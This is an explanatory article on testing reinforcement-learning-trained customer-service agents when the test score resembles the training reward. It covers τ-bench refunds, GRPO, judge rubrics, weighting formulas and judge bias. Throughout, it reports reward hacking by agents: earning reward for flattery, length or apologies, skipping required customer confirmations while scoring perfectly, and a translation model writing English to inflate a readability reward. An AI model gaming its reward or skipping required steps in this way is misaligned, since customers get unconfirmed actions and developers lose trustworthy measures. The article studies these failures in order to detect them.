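# Testing multi-turn service agents when the test score resembles the training reward

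## What is trained, what is tested, and what the two can share

A service agent is a language model that talks with a customer over several turns and uses software tools to look up or change a company's records, for example to answer a billing question, issue a refund or rebook a flight. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. They then need to test whether the agent got better, and the most convenient measure is the score they already built for training. How far they can trust the result depends on what the test has in common with the training.

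### A refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of service agents, simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and written business rules. One of the shop's tasks concerns a customer named Mei Davis, whose order #W2890441 includes a blue steel water bottle at $54.04.

A second language model, the simulated user, plays Davis. It follows an instruction that the agent never sees. Davis wants to return the bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

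The agent has the tools and the rules. It must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It may process only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. A refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes.

A conversation that follows these rules runs roughly like this. Davis asks for the return and the exchange together. The agent asks for a name and zip code, calls a lookup tool, opens the order and sees that its status is "delivered". It looks up the cheaper bed and chair, then explains that only one request can go ahead, and that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Davis chooses the return. The agent reads back the order, the item and the credit card, waits for a yes, and calls the return tool. The order's status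 changes to "return requested". The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

Yao and colleagues score it with an end-state check. Their program compares the final database with the only correct one, and separately looks for the strings "54.04" and "41.64" in the agent's messages. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the program multiplies the two results, so the agent must pass both. The agent can vary its wording and the order of its lookups. The check is fast and leaves little to opinion, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks a rule by issuing the return without waiting for the customer to say yes.

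Developers can cover such gaps with a judge, another language model that grades the trajectory against a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria, usually with weights. A rubric for the refund might include "obtained a yes before the return", "gave both amounts before Davis chose" and "did not ask for the zip code twice". A formula combines the grades into one number. If that number is used for training, it is the training reward, and the model that supplied the grades is the training judge. A judge widens what the reward can cover, but as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the judge's biases then enter the reward directly. If the judge gives higher grades to long or flattering answers, the agent earns reward for length and flattery.

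### What training does with the score

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the basic rule: a positive signal changes the model's parameters so that an action becomes likelier, and a negative one makes it less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the DeepSeekMath paper, derives that signal by comparison. The agent makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt i receives an "advantage" computed from its reward r:

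A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent attempts the Davis task four times and passes once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

Plain GRPO then attaches that one number to everything the agent wrote during the attempt. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train service agents this way, and they note in *Not Every User Says It All* that a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search. If the one passing attempt skipped the confirmation before issuing the return, training would reinforce that omission along with the correct refund.

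If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes the training of a tool-using model for businesses, reports discarding such groups because they carry no signal. But three of those attempts may have asked for confirmation while the fourth did not, and a reward that misses this difference cannot teach the model to ask. Rewarding each turn separately is also difficult. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried simple per-turn rewards on customer-service tasks and saw performance fall by up to 14 percentage points before they recalibrated the rewards.

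### The five parts of a test

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench to measure agents, but Modecrua and colleagues now train on it, and Bao and colleagues train on the retail tasks of its successor, τ²-bench. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks on the first try. Sierra has also corrected many of the original tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable. When a benchmark is used for both training and testing, a high score is hard to interpret without knowing which parts were used for both.

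*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) names three components of τ-bench: the simulated user, the agent with its tools, and the automatic reward. The agent is what the benchmark tests. The reward has three parts of its own: the grader, what it grades, and how the grades combine. A developer can share each of these three parts, the simulated user, and the tasks with training or hold it out.

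| Part | In the refund example | Shared with training | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Davis's order, request and correct end state | The agent practised on this request | A customer and order that training never included |
| Simulated user | The model that plays Davis | The same model with the same prompting | Another model, or a person |
| Judge | The model that grades the trajectory | The training judge | An outside judge, preferably from another model family, or a human expert |
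| Criteria | "Obtained a yes before the return" | The rubric behind the reward | Criteria that never fed the reward |
| Scoring formula | The weights that turn grades into one number | The same weights | Other weights, or a pass only if every criterion holds |

Most published tests share some parts with training. Bao and colleagues test on retail tasks that they kept out of training, but gpt-oss-120b plays the customer in both phases and the same database check scores both. *MedDDC-Eval* (2026), which trains agents for multi-turn medical consultations, tests them with a different version of the judge (DS-V3, where training used DS-3.2) and a separate scoring formula that gives a weight of 0.5 to diagnosis, 0.4 to the course of the conversation and 0.1 to efficiency. However, it uses the same simulator in both phases, and its training reward already targets diagnosis and the course of the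 conversation. Both designs can fairly be called "held-out evaluation", but they guard against different errors.

An end-state check doesn't quite fit the table, because one piece of code serves as both judge and criteria. An agent can't exploit it through writing style, but the check will miss the same kinds of errors in testing as in training.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Lambert distinguishes two ways a rising score can mislead. In overfitting, the model does well on tasks it has seen but worse on new ones, by the same measure. In overoptimisation, the model's score improves on new tasks too, but actual quality stalls or declines because the measure captures it imperfectly.

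An agent trained on a few hundred requests may overfit by picking up the habit of sending bottle refunds to a credit card. Testing on new tasks can reveal this, because when a new customer has paid by PayPal, the refund goes to the wrong place and the end-state check records a failure.

Suppose that training has taught the agent to issue a return as soon as the customer names an item, without waiting for confirmation. This shortcut could well raise the pass rate, because τ-bench allows at most 30 agent actions per task and a shorter conversation leaves less room for error. The shortcut works equally well on new tasks, so the databases end up correct and the score rises even though the agent breaks a rule in every conversation. Changing only the tasks can therefore detect overfitting but not overoptimisation, because the same faulty measure scores the new tasks. It also leaves the simulated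 user's habits in place. Yao and colleagues report a simulated customer who approved the agent's proposed lamp without checking its features, and new tasks would not change that behaviour.

A developer has to change one of the other parts to see overoptimisation. Lambert describes an early example from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues changed the judge. They split a set of human preference data in half and built one reward model from each half. They then trained a chatbot against the first reward model and also scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second.

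*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions against a weighted rubric, then also tested it on criteria kept out of training. Coverage of the expected content rose by five points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half of the untrained model's level. The score that published work usually reports went up, and the harm appeared only on the criteria kept out of training. The size of the drop in medical answers is a poor guide to what would happen in service tasks such as refunds. But service rewards are also often sums in which gains on some items can outweigh harm elsewhere.

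A second judge has its own biases, so a gap between two judges may not mean anything. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly addresses this problem by grading the same answers to unfamiliar tasks every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount raises its whole curve without changing the shape. Constant bias therefore cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, so the divergence must have another cause. This argument covers only constant bias. An outside judge that penalizes long answers would give an agent lower scores as its answers lengthened during training, whatever their quality, and *Rubric Dropout* itself does not treat the stronger judge as ground truth.

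### Recorded conversations and fresh ones

Holding out tasks for a conversational agent can mean setting aside either recorded trajectories or tasks on which the agent has new conversations. *ToolTurns* (2026) sorts earlier tests of tool use in much the same way, into recorded conversations and interactive environments.

With recordings, the agent typically reads a conversation up to some customer turn and writes only the next reply. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a support agent on 4,270 past conversations and tested it this way on 500 others before deploying it to live customers. Continuing with the customer's recorded lines would be risky because, as *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) explains, they may no longer make sense once the model's first reply departs from the transcript. A recorded Davis, for example, would choose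 between two amounts that the new agent never mentioned. *Audio MultiChallenge* therefore keeps the whole history fixed and grades only the last reply. Every model gets the same input, so the replies can be compared directly, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier turns, such as the identity check and the confirmation in a refund.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's verdict changes when it is given conversation history recorded with another model. The conversations cover everyday planning and advice, with no company database. The paper took cases where one model had passed and another had failed in fresh conversations. When the failing model received the customer turns recorded with the passing model, it passed in 45.8% of cases; with the complete recorded history, it passed in 62.5%. When the passing model received the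 failing model's customer turns, it failed in 54.2% of cases; with the complete history, it failed in 60.4%. When models reused their own recordings, the verdict changed in 3.6% of cases with customer turns alone and in none with the complete history.

Chen and colleagues chose these pairs because the two models disagreed, so the rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary pair. Overall pass rates changed much less, from 36.5% in fresh conversations to 35.0% with replayed customer turns and 32.5% with a frozen history. The finding still matters for any comparison of an agent before and after training. Recordings from the untrained version probably shift the trained version's verdicts towards the old result, which would hide both improvement and decline.

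A held-out recording may come from a task that also appears in training. *DeltaTTG* (2026) splits 1,000 recorded trajectories into 750 for training, 50 for validation and 200 for testing. Different trajectories of the same task can fall in both the training and test sets, so *DeltaTTG* labels the result an analysis on seen tasks. If eight recordings of the Davis refund were in the training set and two in the test set, the test would show whether a model can recognise that refund again.

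Fresh conversations on new tasks avoid these problems but introduce noise. Bao and colleagues could not hold their simulated user's random choices constant, so the same agent scored differently each time they tested it. Three runs of one training configuration differed by up to 6.1 points on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Most of the differences between training methods that they set out to measure were smaller.

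## How a whole conversation becomes one weighted score

τ-bench's end-state check needs only a database comparison and a text search. A score that also covers how the agent behaved along the way requires more decisions. The developer has to choose which qualities to grade, on what scale, what the judge reads, how often to call it, how much each quality counts, and how to combine and average the grades. A developer who reuses the score as a test reuses all of those choices.

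### Dimensions, levels and what the judge reads

A dimension is one quality on which the judge grades the trajectory. *ToolTurns*, a benchmark in which agents use web services to answer a request and two follow-ups, has five:

- consistency: the agent's claims agree with the tool results
- relevance: its turns address the request
- efficiency: it makes few unnecessary tool calls and turns
- correctness: the final answer is right, given the tool results
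- adaptability: it copes with vague requests, clarifications and corrections

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) built their test from workflows found in about 350,000 real support transcripts. They grade task completion, adherence to the workflow, tool use, compliance with guardrails, communication and efficiency. *ToolTurns* has no dimension for following company rules because its tasks don't include any. A developer who used *ToolTurns*' five dimensions to score the Davis refund would have nowhere to record that the agent issued the return without waiting for confirmation.

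Each dimension then needs levels. *ToolTurns* uses five, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, while many training rubrics use yes-or-no criteria. Graders agree more easily when there are fewer levels. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports, compared judges with human annotators using macro F1, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of that gap exists because two graders are less likely to match by chance when they have more options. In training, however, fewer levels mean that more attempts tie, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a tie.

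The judge can only grade what it reads. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives its τ-bench judge the agent's actions, the tool results and errors, and the customer's replies, but not the correct end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) gives its judge the full transcript, the business rules and the correct answer. A judge needs the rules to recognize a missing confirmation as an error, and the tool results to catch an agent that announces a refund it never made. Cutting the transcript can also make a judge too harsh. The task-success judge in *ToolTurns* reads only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request, so it can mark an agent down for reusing a fact that the agent looked up two requests earlier.

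Some developers have the simulated user grade the conversation. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the model that plays the customer also assigns a satisfaction score at the end, based on whether the problem was solved and on the customer's final mood. The training reward combines that score with grades for each turn, which are weighted sums over principles such as empathy and business compliance. If the simulated customer is easy to please, that affects both the conversation and the grade. The model playing the customer also can't be expected to detect violations of rules that the customer has never read.

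### One call or several

A developer can ask the judge for all the grades in one call or make a separate call for each dimension. *ToolTurns* makes five calls per conversation, so grading one agent on all 2,620 problems takes 13,100 calls. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains an agent to talk with patients as a caregiver, calls its training judge once per trajectory.

The main argument for grading each criterion in a separate call is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the grades on others. For example, politeness might raise an agent's grade for correctness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grades criteria separately for this reason, and *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work on essays and instruction following in which separate calls tended to bring judges' grades closer to those of humans.

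It remains unclear how much worse the halo effect is in language models than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 judges on essay scoring. Its planned comparison suggested that judges show more halo than the more careful human raters. But when it compared judges and humans on the same two essay sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. None of this evidence comes from service conversations. Scoring each dimension in a separate call does not remove a bias that the judge applies to every dimension.

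### The rubric formula

Once the judge has graded each criterion, a formula turns the grades into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one as a GRPO reward:

R = [Σ(w>0) w·g + Σ(w<0) |w|(1−g)] / Σ|w|

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A positive weight marks something the agent should do, and a negative weight marks a fault. The first sum adds the weights of the good things the agent did, and the second adds the weights of the faults it avoided. Dividing by the total keeps R between 0 and 1.

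Suppose the rubric for the Davis refund has three criteria: "returned the right item to the right card" (+5), "gave both amounts before Davis chose" (+3) and "asked for the zip code twice" (−2). An agent that meets both positive criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1. One that makes the return correctly but omits an amount and asks for the zip code twice scores 5 / 10 = 0.5. An empty answer scores (0 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.2 because it avoids the fault.

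*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids this free credit. It subtracts the weights of faults, divides by the positive weights only, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The empty answer gets 0 / 8 = 0. But an agent that achieves nothing and also asks twice gets −2 / 8, which clipping raises to 0, so the penalty has no effect when the score is already 0.

The choice matters more for testing than for training. Without clipping, the two formulas differ on any one task only by a constant and a scale factor: in the example, the first equals 0.8 times the second plus 0.2. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so both produce the same advantages. A test score has no such correction. If one test gives faults a fifth of the total weight and another gives them half, an agent that does nothing scores 0.2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. (Every weight in the datasets of Mahmoud and colleagues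 is positive, so the free credit does not affect their results.)

### How a wrong answer can outscore a right one

*ToolTurns* weights correctness at 0.30, consistency, relevance and efficiency at 0.20 each, and adaptability at 0.10. Because correctness carries less than a third of the weight, a conversation in which the agent gives a wrong answer but does well on the other four criteria can score higher than one in which the answer is right and everything else is mediocre.

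| Conversation | Correctness | Each other dimension | Weighted sum | Sum × correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth but wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Clumsy but right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 | 0.65 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong answer higher, even though correctness has the largest weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that gains on easy criteria make up for failure on a critical one. Multiplying the sum by correctness produces a gated score and reverses the order, because an answer graded 0 for correctness then scores 0 overall, however polite or fast it is.

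Multiplying the score by the correctness grade helps only if that grade is low when the agent fails. *ToolTurns* describes one conversation in which GPT-5.4-mini failed all three requests and still received 0.925. One level of correctness is worth 0.075 of the total, so the judge must have graded correctness at 0.75 or higher. Multiplying by that grade would have left a score of at least 0.69. The grade was probably high because correctness concerns whether the answer fits the tool results, and an answer can fit them without being what the customer wanted.

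*ToolTurns* therefore reports task success separately, using a judge that decides for each request whether the agent fully met the customer's need. The two measures rank nine agents differently, with a rank correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest weighted score, 0.817, but resolved 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. GLM-5.2 resolved 67.9%, the second-highest rate, but came seventh on the weighted score. Both measures use the same judge model, so a difference in judges cannot explain the disagreement.

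Other designs build the gate into the score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the weighted sum falls to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, applies a penalty within a dimension when the agent breaks a strict criterion, but high scores in other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

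Laskar and colleagues mainly score each conversation as a single pass or fail, though they also report average grades on five dimensions. To pass, a conversation must end well, and a proper transfer to a human or a proper refusal of an out-of-scope request counts as ending well. The grades for workflow adherence and guardrail compliance must both be at least 4 out of 5. The agent must not have invented an action, and a rule-based check must find no hard failure, such as never calling a required tool. The grades for communication and efficiency don't affect the verdict.

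Even GPT-5.4, the best of 17 models, passed the full rule in only 45.0% of conversations, although it passed the rule-based check in 90.6%. The 45.0% is an average over five judges, whose individual figures ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%. A threshold can widen these differences because a disagreement between a 3 and a 4 on one dimension can decide the whole verdict. A threshold also makes a poor reward for a weak agent, because all attempts at a task get the same score if they all fail.

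### TravelBench's corrections

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TravelBench, which tests travel assistants on real queries from a Chinese map service. A judge gives each multi-turn conversation four grades from 1 to 5, for planning, use of information, presentation, and interaction with the customer. The program averages the grades, subtracts 1 and divides by 4 to put the result between 0 and 1. It then multiplies that result by two corrections.

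The first correction is for over-generous grades. A second call, to the "meta-judge", rates how reasonable the first grade was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the program multiplies the score by that rating divided by 5. The second correction, for tool errors, multiplies the score by the share of tool calls that were valid, meaning that the agent named a real tool and supplied the required arguments in the right form.

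Suppose an agent gets grades of 5, 5, 4 and 4. The average is 4.5, which converts to a score of 0.875. A grade of 4 from the meta-judge lowers the score to 0.70, and one invalid tool call out of ten lowers it further to 0.63.

The tool correction changes rankings. Before it was applied, MiniMax-M2 had the second-best score on multi-turn tasks, 78.44 out of 100. About 15% of the model's tool calls were invalid, and the correction lowered its score to 66.79, the fourth-best. Cheng and colleagues argue that the lower score better reflects practical usability, but add that the model may have partly recovered from its mistakes. A customer who eventually got the right itinerary might not care about the failed calls.

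The meta-judge lowered about 3% of scores, mostly for invented facts that the first judge had missed. Both judges use the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so they may well miss some of the same errors.

TravelBench has no dimension for business rules and doesn't check the final records, though both matter in a refund. The tool correction penalizes a malformed call but not a valid call with the wrong content, such as a refund to the wrong card. The penalty is the share of calls that are invalid, so one invalid call out of four lowers the score by 25%, while one out of ten lowers it by 10%. An agent trained on this score could reduce the penalty by making extra valid calls, unless the judge lowered the planning grade for redundancy. A high grade can also offset a low one among the four grades before the corrections apply.

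### End states and repeated runs

τ-bench avoids weights altogether. Because Yao and colleagues multiply the results of their two checks, a perfect message can't make up for a wrong refund. The price is that the score covers only the final records and the required information.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) compared 58 τ²-bench trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect reward with the instructions the agent had received. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. That percentage overstates the harm to customers, because one very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But the reward also doesn't detect when an agent skips a required confirmation.

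The check can also reward inaction, because when the right response is to refuse a refund, the correct final database is the unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that did nothing, and it passed 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Newer benchmarks add checks on what the agent wrote. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench also requires certain plain-language statements about the conversation to be true. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) adds a yes-or-no rubric to 30 of its business tasks where the database alone cannot show whether the agent succeeded.

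A developer scores each conversation, then averages the scores over tasks and usually over repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues run every task three times. When they had the judge grade the same conversations three times, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 points. When the agents held new conversations, the standard deviation was 0.19 to 0.81, so most of the noise came from the conversations. The judge was consistent, but that doesn't show its grades were correct.

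An average can also conceal unreliability. Suppose one agent always completes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 75% chance on every task. Both average 0.75. Yao and colleagues separate them with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, they estimate the chance for that task as

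C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate for k = 4 is 15 / 70, or about 0.21. In the comparison above, the first agent has a pass^4 of 0.75, and the second has 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 tests, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only about 25% on all of eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight only about 2% of the time, so it must have passed some tasks reliably and failed others almost every time. This measure, pass^k, is useful for a company that handles the same request thousands of times. But it misses whatever the underlying check misses, so an agent that skips the confirmation in every run can still have a perfect score.

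### Stated weights and effective weights

The weights in a formula state how much each dimension should count. How much a dimension actually affects training depends also on how far the attempts differ on it. *CompoWorld* (2026) rewrites the GRPO advantage to show this:

A_i = Σ_j w_j (b_ij − p_j) / [W (σ + δ)]

For criterion j, b_ij is 1 if attempt i meets it and 0 if not, p_j is the share of attempts in the group that meet it, and w_j is its weight. W is the sum of the weights, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt meets a criterion, or every attempt fails it, b_ij equals p_j and the term is zero regardless of the criterion's weight.

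Suppose a developer used the *ToolTurns* weights as a training reward and sampled four attempts at one task. All four tie on consistency, relevance and adaptability, so half of the stated weight has no effect on how the attempts compare. They differ a little on correctness (weight 0.30) and a lot on efficiency (weight 0.20).

| Attempt | Correctness | Efficiency | Weighted sum of the two | Advantage |
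|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.300 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.350 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.425 | +1.39 |

Training would discourage both fully correct attempts and reinforce both flawed ones. The standard deviation is 0.125 for correctness and about 0.395 for efficiency. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.038 and 0.079. Efficiency therefore has about twice the influence of correctness, even though its stated weight is a third smaller.

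Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *MO-GRPO*. When the component rewards are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. They also observed the effect when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. The readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

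One remedy is to standardise each dimension within the group before applying the weights. Ichihara and colleagues standardise this way but don't use weights, while *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes both steps. In the four-attempt example, the weighted totals become +0.05, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.05, so training would now favour the two correct attempts.

Standardising can magnify noise when the spread of grades is small and mostly due to chance. If four attempts are equally polite but the judge's politeness grades differ slightly by chance, dividing by that small spread enlarges the differences. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore separates stable differences between answers from the variation in a judge's repeated grades of the same answer.

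A related experiment suggests the worry is practical. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how decisively a judge scores each criterion in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. If a judge gives 0.9 for a met rule and 0.1 for a broken one, but 0.6 for good tone and 0.4 for bad, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so the rule counts four times as much as tone at equal weights. Fan and colleagues used correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap. The share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because rescaling increased the noise on criteria with small gaps.

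Changing the weights may not help when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. The model learned to stay within the limit first. When they trained with GRPO, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a competition exam by less than half a percentage point. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own method, but over-long answers became more common. A developer of a service agent could likewise give credit for a short conversation only when the refund is right, though these results don't show how well that would work with customers.

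The effective weights also shift during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that a fixed rubric separates a model's answers less and less as the model learns to satisfy it. Once an agent has learned to confirm every return, that criterion gives it no further signal, and differences in its score come from the criteria that still vary between attempts. *MetaRubric* (2026) moves weight towards the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. A developer who does this changes the scoring formula during training, so they need a fixed formula to compare the agent before and after.

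Even with a fixed formula, a dimension's influence on a test is proportional to both its weight and how far the tested agents differ on it. The averages that *ToolTurns* reports for its nine agents show how the dimensions' order of importance can change.

| Dimension | Stated weight | Lowest and highest average | Weight × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.433–0.696 | 0.053 |
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.708–0.866 | 0.047 |
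| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.581–0.788 | 0.041 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.569–0.908 | 0.034 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.836–0.924 | 0.018 |

Efficiency separates the agents more than correctness does. GPT-5.4-mini finished 0.008 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the weighted score, and its advantage in efficiency alone contributed 0.018. Opus was slightly better on correctness and resolved 13 percentage points more of the requests. Efficiency can also drive the change in one agent's score after training. A rise of 0.02 in the total could come from a gain of 0.1 in efficiency with no change in correctness, so the developer needs to report each dimension as well as the total.

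## Why the training reward makes a weak test: the formal argument

A rise in the total may not reflect an improvement on any dimension, because every grade also contains the judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* writes a judge's score for one answer as a sum of three terms:

J = q + B + ε

Here q is the true quality, B is the bias (whatever the judge adds or takes away for features such as length or flattery), and ε is random noise. The same sum can describe a service agent's trajectory score. Averaging over the test conversations, and subtracting the average before training from the average after it, gives

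measured gain = quality gain + bias gain + difference in noise

Suppose a refund agent starts training with an average quality of 0.60 and an average bias of 0.05, and finishes with a quality of 0.58 and a bias of 0.15. Ignoring noise, its score rises by 0.08, from 0.65 to 0.73, although its quality falls by 0.02.

### What more tasks can and cannot remove

Testing on more new tasks can expose overfitting and reduces noise, but it does not reduce bias. If chance gives the score of a single conversation a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 conversations has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.002. The bias gain in the example is 0.10 in both cases, so the larger test gives a more precise estimate that still includes the bias.

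Grading each conversation several times doesn't help either. In the essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of 12 judges met the study's standard for consistency with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge was further from a trained human's scores than a second trained human was.

A constant bias, however large, does not change the result of a before-and-after comparison. The same audit found that Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated about equally well with human graders (0.50 and 0.53), but their average scores for the same essays differed by 219 points out of 1,000. If each judge's offset were the same for every essay, both judges would measure the same improvement.

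An offset may not cancel if the judge's version changes between measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer who used the older version before training and the newer one after would see a large decline in an agent that had not changed. Regrading the old trajectories with the new version removes this error. An offset also may not cancel if it depends on quality. On two of the English essay sets, the judges took more points off good essays than off weak ones, which would make a real improvement look smaller. On a third set, the pattern was reversed.

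### How a fixed bias produces a growing error

B depends on what the agent writes, so the judge's preferences can affect the score more after training even if they stay the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose a training judge adds 0.1 to a conversation's score if the agent apologises. If the agent apologises in 20% of conversations before training and 80% after, the average bias rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The measured gain then includes 0.06 for apologies, and would also include it on new tasks if the agent kept the habit.

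GRPO pushes the agent in this direction. Its advantage calculation cancels bias that is equal for all attempts, but not bias that differs between them. If the judge favours apologies and two attempts issue the same correct refund, the one that apologises gets the higher advantage. Noise also affects the advantages, but it doesn't consistently favour any behaviour. Training therefore tends to increase the kind of bias that a before-and-after test with the same judge cannot remove.

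*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average quality stays flat or falls. A developer who sees only J can't tell reward hacking from real improvement, so the paper's experiments add known biases to a judge and track them separately.

An outside judge supplies a second equation. If its score is J′ = q + B′ + ε′, then subtracting its measured gain from the training judge's gives, apart from noise,

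gap between the two gains = bias gain of the training judge − bias gain of the outside judge

Quality cancels out of the gap between the two judges, so a gap is evidence that at least one judge's bias has changed. But if both judges favor apologies equally, the gap is zero even when apologies account for the whole measured gain. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which mathematically models panels and other systems of fallible judges, makes the general point that comparing judges with one another cannot reveal an error they share. Repeated grades on cases with known answers can reveal such an error. For a service agent, these cases could be trajectories in which experts have established whether the agent followed the refund rules.

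An outside judge can also lose its independence. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a paper on search systems, argues that developers can build anything in the evaluator into the system itself, even a whole panel of judges. A judge that filters a service agent's training data is no longer independent of that agent, even if it never supplied a reward.

### Whether many dimensions cancel the bias

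A developer might hope that a score with many dimensions is harder to exploit, because the judge's errors on different dimensions could cancel out. How much they cancel depends on their correlation. Let b_j be the bias gain on dimension j, and let there be K equally weighted dimensions. The developer doesn't know the gains in advance, so treat them as random, each with standard deviation σ and each pair with correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Dividing by K² gives the variance of their average:

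[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Arbuzov gives this formula for several judges who grade one item, but the algebra is the same when one judge grades several dimensions. Adding dimensions shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive. The table gives the standard deviation of the average bias gain as a multiple of σ.

| Dimensions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
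|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five dimensions reduces the standard deviation by about 4%, and adding fifteen more reduces it almost no further. Unequal weights change little. If the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares replaces 1/K, and for the weights in *ToolTurns* that sum is 0.22 instead of 0.20.

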